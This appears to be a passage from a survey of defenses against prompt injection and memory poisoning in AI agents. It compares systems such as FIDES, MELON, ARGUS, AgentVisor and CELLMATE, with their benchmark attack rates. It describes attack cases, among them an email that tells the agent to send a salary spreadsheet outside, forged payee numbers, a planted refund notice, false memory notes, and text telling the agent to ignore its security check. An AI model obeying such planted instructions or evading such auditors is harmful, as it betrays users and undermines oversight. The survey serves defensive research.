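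Signatures don't help when the agent itself writes the false note, as it did in most of the memory attacks described earlier, because the system signs that note like any other. The second defense therefore limits how much influence one note can have. The system finds the 20 most relevant notes, draws five at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times, then a judge model groups the answers and the system returns one from the largest group.

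If one of the 20 notes is false, each draw includes it with probability 5/20, or 0.25. Assuming that the model repeats the false claim whenever it sees the note, the probability that at least three of the five answers are false is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104

The measured attack rate was 8.0%, within this limit. The defense depends on many genuine notes for each false one. Attacks succeeded 37.8% of the time with one false note among 11, and 92.7% with three among 13. An attacker who can plant several notes on the same subject can largely defeat the defense.

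The proof also has a gap. The judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, so two malicious answers can tie with two that share another label. The limit holds only if the system never resolves such a tie in the attacker's favor. If the judge could reliably recognize malicious answers, there would also be little need for a vote.

In a more realistic test, the attacker used the agent normally and got it to write the false note itself. The search results included the note in every trial, but the two defenses together lowered the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. They also lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85% and required ten model calls per question instead of one.

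A rival method, A-MemGuard, had a lower attack rate than SMSR in a comparable test, 3.8% against 8.0%. A-MemGuard compares the model's answers with and without memory and discards the memory if they differ. But a model can't correctly answer questions about a company's private policies without memory, so this check would probably discard many correct notes too.

Sharma argues that no filter that examines only a note's content can guarantee safety, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant note that contains a false claim. For example, a false spending limit can have the same form as the true one, and only its origin or a reliable record of the company's policy would reveal the difference. A filter that rejected every note would block the false ones, but it would leave the agent with no memory.

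## Trials of defenses that protect the decision and the action

Once hostile text is in the context, a defender can still train the model to ignore instructions in data, design the agent to restrict what untrusted text can influence, or use permissions, sandboxes and human approval to limit the damage after an attack has fooled the model. Most trials report one attack success rate with the defense on, so it is often unclear whether the model made fewer bad decisions or software blocked more of the resulting actions.

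### Training the model to discount instructions in data

Developers fine-tune models on examples in which a document or tool result contains a planted instruction, and reward them for continuing the user's task. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy trains models to give system and user messages priority over tool results. StruQ puts the request and the data in separately marked fields and trains the model to follow instructions only in the request field. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the one that serves the user over the one that obeys the planted instruction.

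Training is the only one of the three approaches that makes the model itself harder to fool, and it needs no policies, labels or approvals. It is probably one reason Claude Opus 4.6 refused half of the attacks in RedTeamCUA after reading all of them. Comparing models can't isolate the effect of training, though, because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

Training doesn't guarantee protection either. Kolluri and colleagues note that the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded every time against StruQ combined with an instruction hierarchy. It is hard to teach a model which instructions to ignore, because users sometimes want the agent to follow instructions in an email. Training a model to ignore instructions also doesn't protect it from false data, such as a forged sender.

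### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, has the model write its plan as a program in restricted Python before it sees any outside data. A second model with no tools reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. Each value carries a record of where it came from, and software checks that record before every tool call.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that an ordinary sandbox that lets an agent send email will also let it send stolen data in a plausible email, whereas an origin check can refuse the message because of where its contents came from. The fixed plan prevents an attacker from adding a step, but it also prevents the agent from adding one that a legitimate email calls for.

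FIDES, the Microsoft design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, is more flexible. The agent still chooses its next action after each tool result, but the system controls how much of the result the model sees. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to summarize the coming week's duties from a colleague's email and send the summary to a manager. The email also contains the request to send the salary spreadsheet to an outside address.

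1. The system labels the user's request as trusted. The planner, the model that chooses the actions, reads the request and calls the tool that opens the email.
2. The tool returns the email with an untrusted label. Showing it to the planner would make the planner's context untrusted as well, so FIDES stores the email in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner has a second, quarantined model summarize the contents of the variable. That model reads the hostile line but has no tools. FIDES stores its summary in another untrusted variable.
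4. The planner calls the sending tool with the manager's address and the name of the summary variable. The policy requires that the choice of tool and the recipient come from a trusted context, but allows an untrusted message body, so the call passes.
5. FIDES replaces the variable's name with the summary and sends the message.

The planner never reads the hostile line, so the line can't lead it to send the spreadsheet. The line can still corrupt the summary, and the manager might then receive a false list of duties in the user's name. Under the same policy, an agent that read the email directly couldn't send even an accurate summary, because its context would be untrusted.

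Some tasks can't be done this way because the next step depends on what the email says. The planner can then open the variable, but later calls that require a trusted context will fail. The planner can also restrict the quarantined model to short, fixed answers, as Untrusted Content Masking does, but this has the same risk of a false "yes". A policy may allow such an answer to influence an important action because it carries little information.

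FIDES also records who may read each item. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive text based on both. Requiring every recipient to have permission to read the data would stop the theft of the spreadsheet even if the attacker controlled the planner.

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. Some attacks succeeded without the policy checks, so hiding text from the planner was not enough. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. Its extra machinery lowered task completion by 6.3% when the checks were off. The formal guarantee is weaker than noninterference because it covers data that passes directly into a tool call, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls.

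### Counting the approvals

When a defense blocks a call, the agent can ask the user to approve it, so the task doesn't have to end. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier trials made an unfair comparison, because they allowed the defended agents no approvals while the undefended agents in effect had unlimited approval. Products such as GitHub Copilot already ask the user before taking many actions.

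They therefore propose measuring both the total number of approvals an agent needs across the tasks it completes and the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each. They used these measures to test PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the labels and policies that apply, so that it can look for a plan that complies. The results below are for o3-mini on AgentDojo.

| Agent | Total approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
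|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels and policy checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

(The figure of 17 is calculated from the reported 2.9-fold reduction. The paper also gives some smaller gaps between the completion rates.)

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). On WASP, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals, while the basic agent needed 1.0 to 3.7 per task. WASP is an easy case for this design because its tasks don't require reading what outsiders wrote.

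On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against any of the four agents, but this result depends partly on Kolluri and colleagues' assumption that a person would reject every harmful call and approve every legitimate one. They acknowledge that people who see frequent requests start approving them without much thought. An agent that asks less often may get more careful answers, but the experiment had no human participants, so it couldn't test this.

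PRUDENTIA reduces the number of approvals partly by letting the user endorse a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if the user misses a hostile line in the email, the agent will trust that line too, and the user won't get a second chance to notice it when the agent acts on it.

### Rerunning the agent to find the cause

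Another defense tests what caused the agent's proposed action. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs a second copy of the model on the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it. If both copies propose a similar tool call, the call probably came from the data rather than the user, and MELON stops the agent. It stores the second copy's earlier calls for comparison, because the original may finish part of the user's task before it follows the attacker's instructions.

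With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON lowered the success rate of the strongest of four standard attacks from 51.0% to 1.0%. It also lowered the share of user tasks completed under that attack from 54.1% to 32.9%, and the share completed without any attack from 80.4% to 68.0%. Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who adapted to MELON succeeded far more often.

MELON raised nine false alarms on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. These tasks are a security risk, as Zhu and colleagues argue, but people also want agents to do them, and MELON can't distinguish an instruction the user wanted followed from one the attacker added.

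Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. About 73% achieved their goal through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it could not detect these attacks.

CausalArmor, from 2026, makes the opposite comparison: it removes the suspect text and keeps the user's request. If the proposed action then becomes much less likely, the text was responsible for it. This test is closer to the definition of a changed decision, but a legitimate payment would also become less likely if the bill were removed.

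### Judging each action before it happens

ARGUS, from Weng and colleagues, is designed for tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. It keeps a graph of which texts and actions led to which others, and a model labels each new passage as benign or anomalous. Before an action that changes anything, ARGUS traces each of the action's arguments back to the passages that support it. If any of those passages is anomalous, ARGUS checks whether the benign ones alone would justify the action. It also checks the action against limits it drew from the user's request at the start. If the action fails these checks, ARGUS blocks it and gives the agent a hint for another attempt.

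Weng and colleagues built 40 tasks that leave some detail for the agent to find, and attacked each one in eight ways. They used GPT-4o-mini for both the agent and ARGUS. In the table, the tool filter allows only tools that the user's request seems to need, and DRIFT checks the agent against a plan made from that request.

| Defense | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Unattacked tasks with a blocked action |
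|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | – |
| Tool filter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 25.0% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 35.0% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 7.5% |

ARGUS has the best balance, but its lead over DRIFT in the second column is only three of 40 unattacked tasks. Under attack, the agent completed about a third of its tasks with ARGUS, slightly fewer than with no defense.

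Most of the protection came from labeling the passages. Without that step, the attack success rate rose to 25.0%, close to the undefended rate. ARGUS therefore relies heavily on a model that reads hostile text and judges whether it is suspicious, as a detector does. When attackers who knew the whole design rewrote each attack, their success rate rose only to 5.9%. But the final rewrite was run only once, a much milder test than repeated automated search. For attacks passed between agents, the rate rose from 2.5% to 15.0%.

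*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the auditor from reading the untrusted content. The auditor receives the system prompt, the user's request, a stripped-down history of tool calls and the agent's proposed call. It then checks whether the assistant's role permits the tool, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. The third check should catch a call that replaces the recipient the user named.

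With AgentVisor, the attack success rate was 0.65% overall, and the agent completed 1.45 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks. Neither figure depends on human approvals, because AgentVisor explains each rejection to the agent and lets it try again once. Under indirect attack, the agent completed 66.7% of user tasks when it could retry, but only 13.3% when AgentVisor just blocked calls.

The auditor isn't completely separated from the hostile text. The agent that writes the proposed call has read that text, and the history includes short summaries of tool results, so an attacker could try to reach the auditor through the call or the summaries. The adaptive test used fairly simple text, such as an instruction to ignore the security check, so it is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against a determined attacker.

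*Blocking at the Boundary* compares several auditors on one harder test. Its attacks on Claude Code and Codex take place over several steps while the agent continues its normal work. The researchers paired 479 successful attacks with clean runs of the same tasks and extracted 3,112 messages and tool calls that could have outside or lasting effects. Auditors had to pass or block each one without seeing what happened next.

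The paper's own auditor, PAA, splits an action into parts, such as the payee and the amount, and attributes each to a source. It blocks the action only if an outside source had an important effect that the task didn't justify and also either pushed the agent toward a decision or conflicted with other evidence. The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 5 as the auditing model.

| Auditor and agent | Harmful actions blocked | Other actions blocked | Harmful tool calls blocked | Other tool calls blocked |
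|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Code | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.9% | 7.0% |
| PAA, Codex | 86.0% | 7.7% | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| ARGUS, Claude Code | 44.1% | 32.5% | 75.4% | 48.1% |
| ARGUS, Codex | 47.3% | 15.8% | 77.8% | 20.0% |

ARGUS scored much worse here than in its own trial, partly because it can't judge an agent's final message and the first two columns count those cases as passed. On tool calls alone, it blocked about three-quarters of the harmful ones, but also a great many others. The attacks were also harder, and all of them had already succeeded against the agent. With GPT-5.5 as the auditing model, ARGUS blocked 90.4% of Codex's harmful tool calls and 38.7% of the others, while PAA blocked 77.3% and 14.5%.

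The study also tested a much simpler rule that blocks any action that a source within an attacker's reach could have influenced. This rule blocked between 84% and 100% of the actions that did not advance an attack. Agents constantly read such sources in ordinary work, so exposure to them is almost useless on its own as a reason to block an action.

PAA's low rate of false blocks adds up over a task. With Sonnet 5, PAA interrupted 5% to 7% of the clean runs that contained actions it could interrupt, and withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of clean runs. The researchers replayed recorded runs rather than stopping live agents, so they don't know how many tasks would have recovered. They also didn't test attacks on the auditor, even though it reads text the attacker wrote.

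### Assuming the model has been fooled

A sandbox can restrict an agent's actions without judging the reasons for them. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a sandbox for agents that operate a browser. It checks the requests the browser sends to a website, such as a request to place an order. Rules about clicks would be hard to write, because the same click can open an email on one page and delete it on another.

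Each website supplies a list that matches these requests to actions, along with a set of possible permissions. A language model chooses the permissions the task needs, using only the user's request, and the user confirms them once before the agent starts. Models chose the right permissions for at least 94% of tasks in each category. In one mistake, a model confused adding an item to a wish list with adding it to a shopping cart.

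CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts written to test its enforcement, one for each attacker goal on WASP's GitLab site. The scripts took the harmful steps directly, such as creating an access token or deleting a project, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent.

A forced-exposure test starts with the attack already in the context and estimates the second factor of the risk equation, whether the attack changes the decision. Meng and colleagues started with the decision already changed and tested the third factor, whether the harmful action could still take effect. Because their test was scripted, its result can't depend on a weak attack or a clumsy agent. Either could have caused a low success rate for WASP's own attacks, so such a rate would have shown much less about the sandbox.

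This test still doesn't justify putting a zero in the risk equation. All 12 goals required actions that the permissions ruled out, but an attacker who knows the permissions will choose a goal that fits them. The permissions did allow the agent to comment on issues, and CELLMATE doesn't check what a comment contains, so a script that pasted a secret into one would have succeeded. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's Reddit attacks for a similar reason, because most involve posting harmful content through ordinary comments.

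### The right action with the wrong value

A bill with a forged account number remains a problem for most of these designs. The user asked for the payment, so both the tool and the purpose are legitimate. FIDES can require a trusted account number, but then it has to stop honest bills for approval too. MELON's second copy has no request to pay anything, so it proposes no payment to compare. AgentVisor can't check the number because the user's request doesn't contain one. CELLMATE treats the payment as permitted. ARGUS may detect an added note that contradicts the rest of the bill, but a bill forged from the start may contain no contradiction.

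The AgentPI results from Wang and colleagues support this. Two defenses, MELON and Progent (a system of permission rules for tool calls), stopped attacks on the choice of tool but often missed changed values. Progent also cut the completion rate for ordinary tasks to below 30%. It made the agent faster, but only because it ended so many tasks early.

Sometimes every value in an action is correct but the reason for the action is false. In one attack from *Blocking at the Boundary*, an agent handling refunds read a planted notice that an earlier refund had bounced. It checked the order, the amount and the payee against genuine records, and they matched. It then issued a refund of $3,612.59 that the customer had already received.

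Human approval helps in these cases only if the person has information the agent lacks. A user who doesn't know the electricity company's account number will learn little from seeing it on a confirmation screen. An independent check is more useful, such as a list of saved payees or a rule that allows one refund per order. CELLMATE can count actions to enforce such rules. Without a count, a $50 limit on each purchase would allow two orders of $49. These checks will still block some legitimate actions, including the first payment to a new supplier.

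### Where institutions put the effort

In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends ordinary software safeguards that restrict what the system can do and don't depend on the model, rather than relying on keeping hostile text away from it.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, states a similar idea as a design rule. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. Meng and colleagues credit the software developer Simon Willison with identifying a similar combination of ingredients for a serious attack: sensitive access, untrusted content and outside communication.

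The rule is easy to apply early in a design, and it would immediately flag the email assistant. It helps less with assistants that need all three properties to be useful. Two properties can also be enough for harm, since an agent that reads untrusted pages and posts in public could spread an attacker's message even without access to private data.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on finding attacks and training against them. In a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser, the company described an automated attacker that searches for successful injections, which it then uses to train the agent. It expects prompt injection to remain a long-term problem, like online scams. It advises users to limit the accounts an agent can access and to give specific instructions. Liao and colleagues' results offer some support for giving specific instructions, since attacks on one agent succeeded less often when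 the user's request was detailed.

In November 2025, Anthropic described a similar combination of training on web pages with planted attacks, classifiers that scan untrusted content, and human red-teaming. It reported that about 1% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser succeeded and said this was still a meaningful risk.

Google combines model-based defenses with fixed limits. Its December 2025 design for Chrome includes a separate model that reviews proposed actions without seeing the raw web page, much as AgentVisor does. The browser also restricts which sites the agent can read or act on, and asks the user before sensitive steps such as payments. Meng and colleagues argue that the site restrictions are too coarse because they distinguish only between reading and writing. An agent with permission to write on a shopping site could do much more there than the user asked.

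These positions differ mainly in emphasis, and each suits some products better than others. Fixed limits work well when the developer knows which actions an agent will need. A general assistant has to handle requests nobody anticipated, so its developer has to rely more on the model's judgment or the user's attention.

### What each layer adds

Chrome defends every stage by limiting what the agent reads, training the model and restricting what the agent can do. Attackers then have to get past several defenses, but how much this helps depends on whether the defenses fail against the same attacks. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and another misses 20%, together they will miss 2% if their failures are independent, but 10% if every attack that gets past the first also gets past the second.

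Few measurements of these defenses have been published. In the RedTeamCUA experiments, Operator's two checks together lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 10%, and almost all the warnings came from the prompt injection detector. That suggests the detector accounted for most of the reduction, but neither check would have protected a user who ignored the warnings.

Anthropic also published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 with and without additional safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, the safeguards made attacks less likely to succeed, but an attacker with 200 attempts would still have succeeded more than half the time. The published result doesn't show which safeguard produced the improvement.

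Zhu and colleagues tested two defenses separately and together. With GPT-4o, the average success rate over four attacks was 16.1% with no defense, 9.2% when the system repeated the user's request after each tool result, 0.2% with MELON, and 0.3% with both defenses. Repeating the request added no measurable security to MELON, but it raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 58.8% to 68.7%. That gain alone can be reason enough to keep a defense, and attack success rate doesn't measure it.
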